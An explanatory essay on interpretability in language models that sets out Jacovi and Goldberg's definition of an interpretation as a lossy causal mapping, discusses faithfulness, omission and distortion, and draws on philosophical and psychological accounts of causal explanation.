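# Interpretations as lossy causal mappings: what a readable account of a model's reasoning keeps and what it discards

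## What happens inside a language model, and why can people not read it directly?

Interpretability is the field of artificial intelligence research that studies how a trained model arrives at its outputs. It produces interpretations, which are accounts of the model's workings that a person can follow, such as a paragraph, a highlighted passage, a diagram or a short algorithm. In 2020 Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg proposed defining an interpretation as a map, possibly lossy, from the model's whole reasoning process to a readable account that implies a chain of causes and effects. Understanding this definition requires some idea of what the reasoning process consists of. Most current research studies that process in language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude.

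A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to everything that might come next. It computes these probabilities through a long series of mostly simple arithmetic steps, which depend on billions of numbers called parameters. An automatic training procedure, not an engineer, set the parameters by adjusting them little by little until the model predicted a huge body of text well. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. So no design document explains how the model works, and anyone who wants to know has to study the trained model.

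### From text to a prediction

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The tokenizer described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on its open models, averages just under four characters per token on a sample of English. The model then looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a list of numbers, called its embedding. The rest of the computation consists of changing these lists, and each intermediate number it produces is called an activation.

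The changes happen in layers, one after another. A layer does not overwrite the lists. It computes something from them and adds the result, so that whatever earlier layers put there is still present unless a later layer happens to cancel it. Researchers call the running lists the residual stream; Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, compare it to a shared memory that each part of the network can use. If x stands for the stream as it enters a layer, a standard layer makes two additions:

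x′ = x + Attention(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

and x″ goes on to the next layer.

Attention moves information between tokens. Each layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel, and each head computes three short lists of numbers at every position: a query, a key and a value. The head multiplies the query at the current position by the key at each position it may draw on, and turns the products into weights that add up to 1. It then adds up the values at those positions, in proportion to their weights, and writes the result into the current position. Sawant and Krejčí give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats the word "Aunt". The queries and keys single out the earlier passage, and the values carry "Sally" forward to the second "Aunt".

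The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately. In its classic form, it multiplies the list by a large table of parameters to get a much longer list, sets the negative entries to zero, and multiplies by a second table to get back to the original length. Without the middle step, the two multiplications would be equivalent to a single one. Barez and colleagues associate MLPs with transforming information and retrieving facts, and attention with routing, though they present this as a tendency.

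After the last layer, the model turns the list at the final position into one score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities. A run from tokens to probabilities is called a forward pass. To produce a longer text, a program uses the probabilities to pick a token, appends it, and runs the model again on the extended text. A 200-token answer takes about 200 forward passes, and each chosen token influences everything that follows.

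### A causal model that anyone can rerun

A forward pass runs layer by layer, and the tokens and parameters determine every activation. Each layer computes its values from those of earlier layers, so layer 12 cannot influence layer 11. A later token also cannot influence the activations at an earlier one, because the standard design blocks attention to later positions.

This makes the network a causal model in the technical sense. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) define a causal model as a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the values of certain other variables, called its parents. A causal graph has an arrow from each parent to every variable it helps determine. Researchers studying a disease or an economy have to infer this graph from incomplete evidence, but for a neural network they already have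 it, because the program that runs the model specifies every arrow. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) state in a heading that the compute graph is the causal graph. Their claim is only about the network's own computation, and they add that they are not claiming that networks form causal models of the world or learn to reason about causes.

Researchers who know the rules can also intervene on the computation. They set an internal value by hand, run the rest of the computation, and compare the outcome with the undisturbed run. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a small circuit of gates, each of which outputs 1 if its two inputs match and 0 if they differ. Gate B1 compares inputs A1 and A2, gate B2 compares inputs A3 and A4, and gate C compares B1 and B2. When A1 to A4 are 0, 0, 1, 0, the first pair matches, so B1 is 1, and the second pair differs, so B2 is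 0. B1 and B2 differ, so C is 0. If B2 is then held at 1 and the circuit is run again on the same inputs, C becomes 1. A3 and A4 no longer affect C, because the intervention replaced the rule that made B2 depend on them.

The same operation works on a language model, with activations in the place of gates. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, write the comparison as a difference:

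m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

Here x is the input, z is the internal value under study, z₁ is the value z would normally have, and z₂ is the value the experimenter gives it. The measure of the output is m, which could be the score of the correct next word, and "do" means that someone set the value from outside the model.

The results of these interventions are exact but can be hard to interpret. McGrath and colleagues gave a language model with 7 billion parameters prompts that break off in the middle of a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner professionally plays. They replaced the output of one layer's attention with the output the same layer had produced on a different prompt, a method called an interchange intervention or activation patching. For most layers and prompts, the score of the model's preferred answer fell by less than the layer had been contributing to it, even though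 later layers had also depended on that layer and its replacement could have lowered the score further. When the researchers disabled the attention in layer 18 in one example, the attention in layer 20 contributed more than it had in the undisturbed run and made up part of the shortfall. The experiment shows how the altered network behaves, but it does not settle how much layer 18 mattered in the unaltered one, because the two natural measures, the layer's own contribution to the score and the drop in score when it is disabled, disagree.

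### The gap in scale

Take a hypothetical model with 32 layers and 4,096 values per token per layer, and give it a text of 1,000 tokens, which is a page or two. The residual stream alone then runs through

32 × 4,096 × 1,000 = 131,072,000

intermediate values. An explanation of what the model did might be thirty words long. Each word would have to answer for more than four million values.

These dimensions are ordinary for a small model. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, another open model, both have exactly this number of layers and this width, according to the table of architectures in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026). The count also leaves out most of the computation. In the Llama model, the long list inside each MLP has 14,336 entries, which adds another 459 million values over the same text. Each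 of the 32 layers also has 32 attention heads. For every position in the text, each head computes one weight for that position and one for each earlier position, which adds about 513 million values. The total is more than one billion values for one prediction over a page or two of text.

Large models widen the gap. The largest version in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on an open Chinese model family, has 61 layers and a width of 7,168, and its developers trained it on sequences of up to a million tokens. By the same arithmetic, a million-token text gives about 437 billion values.

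The size of these lists is harder to deal with because most entries have no single meaning. If entry 2,017 were known to mean "the text is about baseball", a reader could skip to the entries of interest. But an individual neuron, meaning a single entry in one of these lists, often responds strongly to several things that seem unrelated to a person. Barez and colleagues use the standard term polysemantic for such neurons. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents far more properties than it has entries. A list of 4,096 numbers has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to each other, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. If the network uses these, it spreads each property over many entries, so a single entry helps represent many properties. Barez and colleagues class superposition as a working hypothesis in the field, with considerable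 evidence but no rigorous proof.

Researchers have therefore looked for better units than the single neuron. A feature is a direction or unit in the network's activity that responds to a recognisable property, such as the colour blue or words of praise. A circuit is a part of the network's causal graph that a researcher proposes as the cause of a given behaviour. Both are selective, since a feature leaves out the rest of the activity at that point and a circuit leaves out the rest of the graph. A network may also represent things for which people have no word, as Barez and colleagues note.

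### Why complete access is not enough

Geiger, Harding and Icard open their paper with a thought experiment in which scientists can record and alter neural activity with unlimited precision while a person or animal performs any task. Many philosophers and cognitive scientists have held that nearly all the work of explaining thought and behaviour would still remain, because a good explanation of intelligent behaviour usually sits at a higher level than the firing of cells. Such access is a fantasy in neuroscience, but researchers who study artificial networks come close to having it, and only computing power limits what they can observe and change. Yet the recording they get consists of a billion numbers, and nobody can tell from looking at it why the model wrote "baseball".

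Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) argue in *Mechanistic?* that explaining requires distillation, because real systems have many pathways to any outcome and a complete explanation would be burdensome and counterproductive. This seems right for any explanation meant for a person, even one who could take in the complete record. Someone who asks why the model wrote "baseball" wants to know which of the billion values made the difference, and a list of all of them doesn't answer that question.

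Distilling involves a map, in the mathematical sense of a rule that assigns one output to each input. Some maps are lossless. Converting the distances on street plans from yards to metres, for example, preserves every difference between two towns' plans, and anyone can convert the numbers back. Geiger and colleagues describe a similar case for causal models. They replace B2 in their circuit of gates with a new variable, chosen so that either version of the circuit can be calculated from the other. The new version loses no information, but it still has seven variables.

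Suppose a visitor at the station asks the way to the hospital, and someone answers, "Go straight on to the church, turn left, then take the second street on the right." The speaker has applied a lossy mapping to the street plan, which means that different inputs can lead to the same output. The town could rename its streets or build a school on the far side of the church, and the directions would stay the same. Nobody could redraw the street plan from the directions alone. The loss consists of the differences between street plans that the directions don't show, and the visitor has little need for them.

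The input text and a copy of the model give a lossless account of a forward pass, because the tokens and parameters determine every value. This account can be much shorter than a record of all the activations, but it includes the very model that the reader could not understand. An account that a person can read in a minute has to be lossy, and somebody has to decide what to leave out. Directions to a hospital, for example, might omit a hill that matters to a cyclist. An account can also be false, however much detail it includes. If the directions give a left turn at the church and there isn't one, the visitor will not reach the hospital.

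## What does it mean to define an interpretation as a lossy mapping?

### Accurate to what?

Researchers call an account of a model's reasoning faithful if it is accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, surveyed how the term was used in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text, and found no consistent, formal definition. Researchers commonly described a faithful interpretation as one that reflects the model's true reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg asked what a model's reasoning process is and how anyone could compare two of them.

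They could at least separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an interpretation is to people. They imagine a system that highlights words in a model's input, supposedly to show what the model relied on. It highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because the odd-looking highlights would warn them off wrong answers, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

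To judge whether an interpretation was faithful, researchers mostly tested for properties they expected a faithful one to have. Some assumed that two models that make the same predictions must reason in the same way, so a method that interprets them differently is unfaithful. Others assumed that similar decisions on similar inputs must come from similar reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg set out these assumptions without defending them.

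A dispute from the same year shows the trouble with leaving the word undefined. A neural module network turns a sentence into a small program and runs it with modules, each of which is meant to do one simple job. For the sentence "All the dogs are black", to be judged true or false of a pair of images, the program is

equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))

The program finds the dogs, counts them, counts the black ones, and compares the two numbers. Researchers had considered such programs faithful interpretations because the model does run these modules in this order. In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) checked the modules' intermediate outputs. In one example, the model answered correctly, but its "find" module missed a dog because it was doing part of the "filter" module's job.

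Subramanian and colleagues drew the correct boxes by hand for 536 examples and scored the modules' choices from 0 to 1. The most accurate module network judged 71.2% of the sentences correctly, but its modules scored only 0.11 out of an attainable 0.89. A redesigned and specially trained version scored 0.47 and judged 68.7% of the sentences correctly. They concluded that the program of an ordinarily trained network does not faithfully explain its behaviour.

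The order of the modules is correct, but the name "find" is misleading. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) took up the case in a second paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, where they called the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete". They thought the causal chain was accurate, but the names led people to ascribe to the modules a purpose they did not serve. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. An account is causally faithful if it is right about a variable and its role in producing the output, and semantically faithful if the human description of the variable fits what it encodes. Whether the account of the module network is true depends on whether the names are part of it. If they are, the account is false because "find[dogs]" misdescribes what the module does. If the account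 covers only which module feeds which, it is true, and the reader misreads it.

### The four definitions

Jacovi and Goldberg define their terms in a glossary at the end of the second paper and warn that these definitions are not universal.

- An unfolding causal chain is a path of causes between events, in which a cause must occur before its effect.
- An interpretation is a "(possibly lossy) mapping" that turns the model's full reasoning process into something a person can read, and that at least implies a chain of causes and effects within the process.
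- An interpretation is faithful if the causal chain it describes is accurate to the model's full reasoning process.
- An explanation is the process of conveying causal information about a model's decision to a person, who they assume will always read intent into the explainer's actions.

The mapping's input is the full reasoning process, so neither the model's answer nor a list of its parameters is enough. Jacovi and Goldberg do not specify how much detail a description of this process should include. For a neural network, a natural choice is to include every activation and every dependency between activations.

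The output of the mapping can be anything a person can read, such as a paragraph, a diagram, a short algorithm or a few highlighted words. The definition only requires an account to imply a causal chain, because highlighted words would not count as interpretations if the chain had to be explicit. A yellow mark over "wonderful" describes no events, but people read it as a claim about causes because they know the convention that marked words mattered to the decision.

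An account that implies no causal chain leaves nothing to check. Jacovi and Goldberg think this is why researchers keep questioning heat maps, which shade each word of the input by its supposed importance. They argue that nobody has proposed a causal chain in which the model uses such a map to decide.

In their first paper, Jacovi and Goldberg held that an interpretation loses information by definition, because it only approximates the reasoning. Under the later wording, which adds "possibly", it may lose nothing. For example, if the whole model is a list of three rules, a person can read the entire process directly.

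Only the definition of explanation mentions a reader. An interpretation's faithfulness depends on the account and the process, not on whether anyone reads it. Misreadings arise when someone conveys the account to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg use a separate term, aligned faithfulness, for a faithful account that also fits the intent people read into it.

### Merged processes

Jacovi and Goldberg give their definition in words, but it goes easily into symbols. Let P be the set of possible processes and A the set of readable accounts. An interpretation method is then a map

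f : P → A

which assigns to each process p an account f(p). The map is lossy if there are two different processes p and q with f(p) = f(q). Someone who has only the account cannot tell whether it came from p or from q. The processes that share p's account form the set

[p] = { q in P : f(q) = f(p) }

and a reader of f(p) learns that the process lies somewhere in this set. The map is lossless if every such set has exactly one member.

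For language models, these sets have to be enormous. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens, and each produces a different process because the embeddings differ from the start. There are at most 10¹²⁰ thirty-word accounts that can be written from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, so each account has to cover at least 10⁴⁸⁸⁰ texts on average.

Different networks can share an account too, and Sun and Toneva (2026) build their theory on this fact in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every model that fits one also fits the other, which in effect defines an account by the set of processes it merges. To test the idea, they hand-coded six algorithms as transformers, the type of network behind language models. Each algorithm checks whether a list of ten numbers contains every number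 from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and compare it with the expected sequence, and the other two look for duplicates by counting. From each network they generated 100 variants with different architectures and parameters but the same algorithm. "It sorts the list and compares it with 1 to 10" accurately describes all 100 variants of a sorting network, so nobody could reconstruct any one of them from that description.

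### One review, three maps

Suppose a program uses two neural networks to label film reviews as positive or negative. A selector reads the review and picks one word, and a predictor sees only that word and chooses the label. For the review "Thin plot, but the acting is wonderful", the selector picks "wonderful" and the predictor answers "positive". Here are three ways to map this process to an account.

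A complete dump lists every activation in both networks and the rule that produced it. No two processes have the same dump, so this mapping loses no information. The dump is perfectly accurate, but it is not an interpretation by Jacovi and Goldberg's definition because nobody can read it.

A two-step chain might be "The selector picked 'wonderful', and from that word alone the predictor answered 'positive'." With seven different words to pick and two labels to give, only 14 accounts of this form are possible for the review, however the engineers trained the two networks. The same account would describe a selector that recognises praise or one that always picks the last word, and a predictor that uses the meaning of "wonderful" or one that answers "positive" to everything. These programs would behave very differently on other reviews. Still, the reader learns that "thin" never reached the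 predictor, so somebody who thinks the label is wrong can start by examining the selector's choice.

The last map sends every process to the same sentence: "The program ran on the review and produced a label." The sentence is easy to read and implies a very short causal chain. It is true of every process in P, so it can't be unfaithful, but it is worthless because the reader already knew it.

An interpretation therefore needs to be more than faithful, since anyone can guarantee faithfulness by saying almost nothing. The dump and the constant sentence are both accurate, but the dump contains too much detail and the constant sentence too little.

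### Omission and distortion

The two-step chain is faithful because the program's predictor sees only one word. The same account would be unfaithful to an ordinary language model, whose attention heads draw on all seven words in layer after layer. The label may be the same, and "wonderful" may even have contributed most to it, but the model never set the other six words aside. Including that step in the account is distortion, which means adding a cause or link that the process doesn't have.

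A more modest account of the language model is "The word 'wonderful' raised the score for 'positive'." An experimenter could confirm this by replacing the word and rerunning the model. The account omits "acting", which may have helped, and "thin", which may have counted against the label, as well as everything that happened between the input and the output. It is still faithful by Jacovi and Goldberg's definition because the one causal link it contains is real, and it would remain faithful however many other causes the process had. Changing it to "Only the word 'wonderful' raised the score" could make it a distortion, because it would then rule out causes that it had previously just omitted.

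Jacovi and Goldberg's first paper did not distinguish these failures. It called strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" that researchers will probably never find. Since an interpretation loses information, they argued, the pigeonhole principle guarantees inputs on which it deviates from the model's reasoning. But the principle shows only that if there are more processes than accounts, at least two processes must share an account. That account may still be true of both, just as the same directions to the hospital can be correct in two towns. The argument works only if "faithful" means reproducing the process in full. The later definition drops that requirement, so researchers test only the causal chain that the account describes.

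Distortions can be hard to notice when they accompany something true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) examines a method in which one component describes an activation in words and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description. The description passes the test if the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The paper considers a description that links an activation to apologetic words such as "sorry" and adds that the activation is the model's decision to break bad news gently. The link to apologetic words may be enough to rebuild the activation, in which case the description could pass even if the claim about a decision is false.

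Some researchers also want faithfulness to rule out certain omissions. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), which deals with the step-by-step text that models write before an answer, requires a faithful explanation to identify all causally important factors and correctly describe how they relate, though it allows that an incomplete text can be informative about the model's reasoning. Suppose the reviewer's name shifted the label as much as the word "wonderful" did. An account that mentioned only the word would be faithful by Jacovi and Goldberg's definition but unfaithful under the stricter rule. Anyone checking the program for bias would want the stricter rule, but they would have to decide which factors are important before they could call an account faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg's definition separates that decision from whether the account is true.

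### What the definition leaves open

The definition in the second paper permits loss but does not specify which losses matter or how much is too much. It therefore does not provide the criteria Jacovi and Goldberg called for in their first paper, which would let people decide when a method is "sufficiently faithful" to be useful, perhaps for one task and not another, or for some inputs and not others.

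Later attempts to fill the gap have produced several conflicting standards. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares existing tests and shows that they can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. One test keeps only the words an explanation highlights and checks whether the model still favours its answer. Another deletes those words and checks whether the model stops favouring it. If a review calls a film both "wonderful" and "superb", highlighting only "wonderful" could do well on the first test and badly on the second, because "superb" remains after the deletion. The tests can disagree without either being defective, because the first checks whether the highlighted words are enough for the answer and the second checks whether the model needs them. Readers can't tell from the highlighting alone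 which of these is being claimed.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is a common but incompletely specified requirement, and that the reasons for specifying it one way or another have to come from the setting. They examine the notices that US lenders must send when they refuse someone credit, which have to list the "principal reasons". That wording gives lenders some room to omit minor factors but doesn't let them invent a major one. Even with it, they find that some choices in one bank's proposed procedure remain unjustified.

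How much loss is acceptable also depends on who is reading. An explanation for an applicant who wants to know what to change before reapplying can leave out a factor that moved the score by one per cent. But if that factor is a proxy for the applicant's race, a regulator looking for unlawful discrimination needs to see it.

The definition also does not identify a single correct map. Sun and Toneva cite a 2025 result by Méloux and colleagues that one circuit can fit several high-level algorithms and one algorithm can fit several circuits. Two researchers who study the same network could therefore produce different accounts, and the definition includes no rule for choosing between them.

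### Other ideas of what to report

Researchers who call their work mechanistic often have a narrower target. In the technical sense that Saphra and Wiegreffe describe, an interpretation must identify causal mechanisms at the level of the model's intermediate representations. This excludes mere correlations between activations and properties of the text, as well as tests that only compare inputs with outputs. An even narrower version requires a complete causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe give the example of a model that continues the sequence "ABABA" with "B". Attention heads known as induction heads find an earlier "A" and attend to the token after it. Under the stricter version, identifying these heads is only part of an interpretation, because it does not explain how the model recognises the repeating pattern or how it gets from attending to "B" to predicting it.

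*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) adopts a similar rule from Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who require a continuous, step-by-step causal chain. Such rules allow an account to lose causes that run alongside the chain, but not the steps between its start and end. Jacovi and Goldberg's definition has no such rule, so it allows an account that goes straight from the word "wonderful" to the label.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a different kind of output, which reports a system's propositional attitudes. These are states such as believing that something is so or wanting it to be so, and he allows for versions that do not require a mind, such as a thermostat's "goal". His long-term aim is a thought log that another program would compile from facts about the system's computation. In his short example, a chess system has the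 goal of winning, judges with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, adopts the goal of making that move, and makes it.

This log would be lossy too, because a complete one could be infinitely long. A system that believes P arguably also believes "P or Q" for every Q. A plain list of attitudes also may not show which attitudes caused which. Chalmers suggests adding links from earlier attitudes to the later ones they helped to form. With these links, the log would describe a causal chain in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense.

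It fits their definition less well in another respect. On many theories of meaning, what a state is about depends partly on the system's surroundings. If two identical computers ran the same computation, one on Earth and one on a planet where the clear liquid in the rivers was not water, only the first would have beliefs about water. The same process would then need two different logs, and a map that takes only the process as input could not produce both. Chalmers's options include adding facts about the environment to the interpretation's input, or replacing "water" with a description such as "the clear liquid around here".

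The furthest departure is to require only that an account reproduce the model's outputs. A surrogate is a simpler model that researchers fit to the answers of a complicated one, and its fidelity is the share of those answers it reproduces. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) applies the same idea to language models' explanations of themselves. It counts an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs, on the grounds that this is mainly what people want explanations for. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls agreement in outputs behavioural faithfulness and distinguishes it from explanatory faithfulness, where the steps of the account match the model's internal mechanisms.

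An account of a network can predict its answers and still be wrong about how it works. Sun and Toneva's 600 number-checking networks were each right at least 96% of the time, whether they sorted or counted, so their answers revealed little about their methods. Their internal representations differed much more. On a measure of similarity between those representations, the sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the counting algorithms. Someone told that a counting network sorts its list could predict its answers almost perfectly, even though the account is false from the first step. They might never discover the error unless they tried to repair the network by looking for the part that sorts.

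## Which causes does a readable chain keep, and which does it drop?

Even a correct account of the counting network would omit nearly everything that happens inside it. Jacovi and Goldberg's definition doesn't specify which causes to keep. Philosophers and psychologists have studied this choice for decades, mostly through examples like car crashes and house fires. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) surveyed their work for AI researchers, and Jacovi and Goldberg drew heavily on it.

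### Five kinds of chain

Miller reports five kinds of causal chain, or path from cause to effect, that the psychologist Denis Hilton and colleagues distinguish.

| Kind | How the events are related | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | The result needs both events, in either order | Two people each flip a coin and win if both coins land heads. It doesn't matter who flips first. |
| Coincidental | One event causes the other this time, but not as a rule | Someone smokes a cigarette and the house burns down. |
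| Unfolding | One event brings about the next, here and in general, and they can't swap places | Someone flips a switch, current runs to the lamp, and the lamp lights up. |
| Opportunity | The earlier event makes the later one possible | An electrician installs the switch, so that someone can flip it later. |
| Pre-emptive | One event produces the result before another can | A woman unlocks the car with her key just before her husband presses the remote, which would also have unlocked it. |

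In a footnote, Jacovi and Goldberg restrict themselves to unfolding chains. They give no argument for this, and add that the other kinds may be relevant too. Their main example comes closest to a reason. It is a system like the film-review program, where the selector's choice leads to the predictor's decision much as the switch causes the current to flow. But their glossary entry for "unfolding causal chain" repeats Miller's definition of causal chains in general, so it doesn't really keep to the restriction.

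Unfolding chains suit a forward pass in one respect, because the layers always run in the same order and by the same rules. But networks can also contain other causal structures. Two attention heads in the same layer may both contribute to a result without either coming first. When McGrath and colleagues disabled the attention in layer 18, layer 20 partly compensated. A description of that network as a simple sequence of steps would leave out this backup, and readers would be surprised when the model kept working without layer 18's attention.

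### How much of the history does an explanation need?

The philosopher David Lewis, in *Causal Explanation*, argues that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. His example is a car crash caused jointly by an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car. If any one of these had been missing, the crash would not have happened, or would have been much less likely. Lewis also counts the causes of these causes as causes of the crash, including the birth of the driver's grandmother. The history also includes the steps between the listed causes and the crash. In the last second, the corner and the other car caused a swerve, the swerve helped to cause a skid, and the driver then braked, which made matters worse. There were further steps between these.

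One person may say the cause of a crash was the tyre, another the driver's drunkenness, and a third the bad upbringing that made him reckless. Lewis thinks they agree that the crash's causal history includes all three, but disagree about which part matters most for some purpose, such as assigning blame or preventing the next crash.

An account can explain something without naming a particular cause. Lewis discusses a doctor's remark that opium put a patient to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue." The remark excludes a possible history in which opium is inert and the merchants who sell it secretly give every user a real sleeping drug, even though it seems to explain nothing. In the earlier terms, an account f(p) narrows the process down to a set [p], and it explains something if that set leaves out at least one process the reader had considered possible.

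Lewis requires little of an explanation, but grants that some explanatory information is worth more than other information. Michael Strevens argues in *Depth* that a good explanation is the least detailed causal story that still makes the event certain or highly probable. It keeps the details that affect whether the event happens, which are called difference-makers, and drops those that affect only how. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews article on *Depth*, the procedure starts with a set of true statements that causally entail the event and extracts the difference-makers from it.

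Suppose a model gives a seven-word film review a score of 3.7 for "positive" and 1.2 for "negative", and outputs the label with the higher score. A readable account can drop the word count, because the label "positive" still follows from the other facts. It can also drop the exact scores, as long as it keeps the fact that "positive" scored higher, since the label doesn't follow without it.

This rule can fail when there is a backup cause. Suppose Billy throws a stone that shatters a bottle, and Suzy's throw would have shattered it if his had not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* raise the worry that someone could delete Billy's throw from the list of statements and still derive the shattering from Suzy's, in which case the rule would discard the real cause. Strevens (2007) notes in *Mackie Remixed* that philosophers have built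 increasingly sophisticated versions of the simple test "would it have happened anyway?" to get such cases right. The same problem arises in networks with backup components.

### What people select

People choose causes more loosely when they explain events to each other. Hilton drew the causal graph of a story about a fatal car accident that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had used in a study. The story is only a few paragraphs long, but the graph has more than 20 events and 30 causes, all relevant. People asked to explain the accident would mention one or two. Miller reviews the evidence on which causes people choose, but some of it comes from studies that asked which event they would undo in imagination, which is not quite the same as asking which they would cite.

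In a story used in Kahneman and Tversky's study, a truck driven by a teenager on drugs hits and kills Mr Jones. One group read that Mr Jones had taken an unusual route home, and another that he had taken his normal route but left early. Participants imagined they were in his family and completed a sentence beginning "If only". They tended to change whatever was unusual in their version of the story. Participants who instead imagined they were in the teenager's family more often changed something the teenager had done.

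Abnormal events also make better explanations. Hilton and Ben Slugoski give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. "Because of faulty seals" seems a better explanation than "because there was oxygen in the atmosphere". The explosion needed both, but oxygen is present at every shuttle launch and faulty seals are unusual.

People prefer explanations that cite human actions, especially deliberate ones, to those that cite natural events. Hilton and colleagues asked participants to rate explanations of an accident on an icy road. The water on the road came from someone spraying it there on purpose, someone putting it there unintentionally, or a storm. Participants rated the deliberate action as the best explanation and the storm as the worst.

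Ideas of right and wrong also influence these ratings. Jana Samland and Michael Waldmann described a department where only administrative assistants were allowed to take pens from the cupboard. A professor and an assistant each took one, leaving none. Participants rated the professor's contribution to the shortage more than three times as strong as the assistant's. In another story, a doctor and an intern who lacked the authority both signed for a drug, and the double dose cured the patient. Participants rated the intern's contribution only slightly higher than the doctor's. They seem to have been judging responsibility as much as causation.

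The evidence that people prefer near causes to distant ones is weaker. In one study, participants played a teacher setting an exam, and they picked easier questions if the students had already studied than if they had not. The researchers concluded that people find recent events easier to mentally undo, but choosing exam questions is a different task from explaining an event. In the ice experiment, participants showed little preference for the nearer of two causes when both were of the same type, such as two natural events.

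### One label and three foils

Most explanations also depend on what the person asking expected instead. This alternative is called the foil, the "that" in "why this rather than that?" The philosopher Peter Lipton proposed that a good answer cites a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the history of the foil. Miller illustrates this with an imaginary classifier that sorts pictures of small animals by their features.

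| Animal | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | no | 8 | no | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | no | 2 | yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | yes | 5 | yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 |

Suppose the classifier labels a picture as a fly. The right explanation depends on which alternative the question names, even though the picture and the computation stay the same. If someone asks why it chose a fly rather than a beetle, the answer is that the animal has five eyes instead of two, because flies and beetles match on everything else. If they ask why it chose a fly rather than a bee, the answer is that the animal has no stinger and only two wings. The eyes are no longer relevant, since a bee also has five. If they ask about a spider, the answer is the number of legs, eyes and wings, but not the absence of a stinger, since spiders don't have one either.

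These answers assume that the classifier uses the features in the table. If it told flies from beetles by their colour, "because it has five eyes" would be a distortion, however well the number of eyes separated the two animals. A foil helps us choose among causes, but it can't establish that something is a cause.

Researchers make a similar choice when they pick the second input for an interchange intervention. If a component has the same value on both inputs, swapping it changes nothing, even if the model relies on that component every time it runs. The second input therefore acts as a foil, and changing it can reveal different components.

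### From a graph to a line

Lewis describes a causal history as roughly a tree, with many branches that meet at the event. It isn't quite a tree, because branches can also split. The driver's recklessness, for example, led to the crash both through his drunkenness and through the bald tyre.

"He was reckless, so he got drunk, so he crashed" follows only one of these branches. Each link is real, so the account is faithful, but it omits the tyre. "He was reckless, so he let his tyre wear out, so he got drunk, so he crashed" includes both branches but wrongly makes the tyre a cause of the drinking. Describing a branching graph as a single chain means leaving branches out or joining them with links that don't exist.

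A line also doesn't show how causes combine. Take two components, A₁ and A₂, that both feed into a third, B. Each has the value 1 in a normal run and 0 if an experimenter removes it. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, build two of the possible combinations in a toy network, using the function max(0, x), which turns negative numbers into zero:

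OR: B = 1 − max(0, 1 − (A₁ + A₂))

AND: B = max(0, A₁ + A₂ − 1)

In the third type, the ADDER, the contributions add up. Weights and a threshold make the case more awkward. Suppose the score is 3A₁ + 2A₂ and the model answers "positive" if the score is at least 2.5.

| | Both present | A₁ removed | A₂ removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR: value of B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| AND: value of B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
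| Weighted sum: score | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Weighted sum: "positive"? | yes | no | yes | no |

In the OR case, removing either cause alone leaves B at 1. A researcher who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither mattered, even though removing both takes B to 0. In the AND case, removing either cause takes B from 1 to 0, so each looks like the whole cause. The two effects add up to 2, although B can fall by only 1.

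In the weighted sum, only removing A₁ changes the label, so A₁ looks like the sole cause even though A₂ supplied two of the five points. Raising the threshold to 4 would make both necessary, as in an AND gate, and lowering it to 1 would make either one enough.

"A₁ contributed to B" is true in both the OR case and the AND case, so someone who has only that sentence can't tell which case applies. The difference matters for a repair because disabling A₁ stops B in the AND case but not in the OR case.

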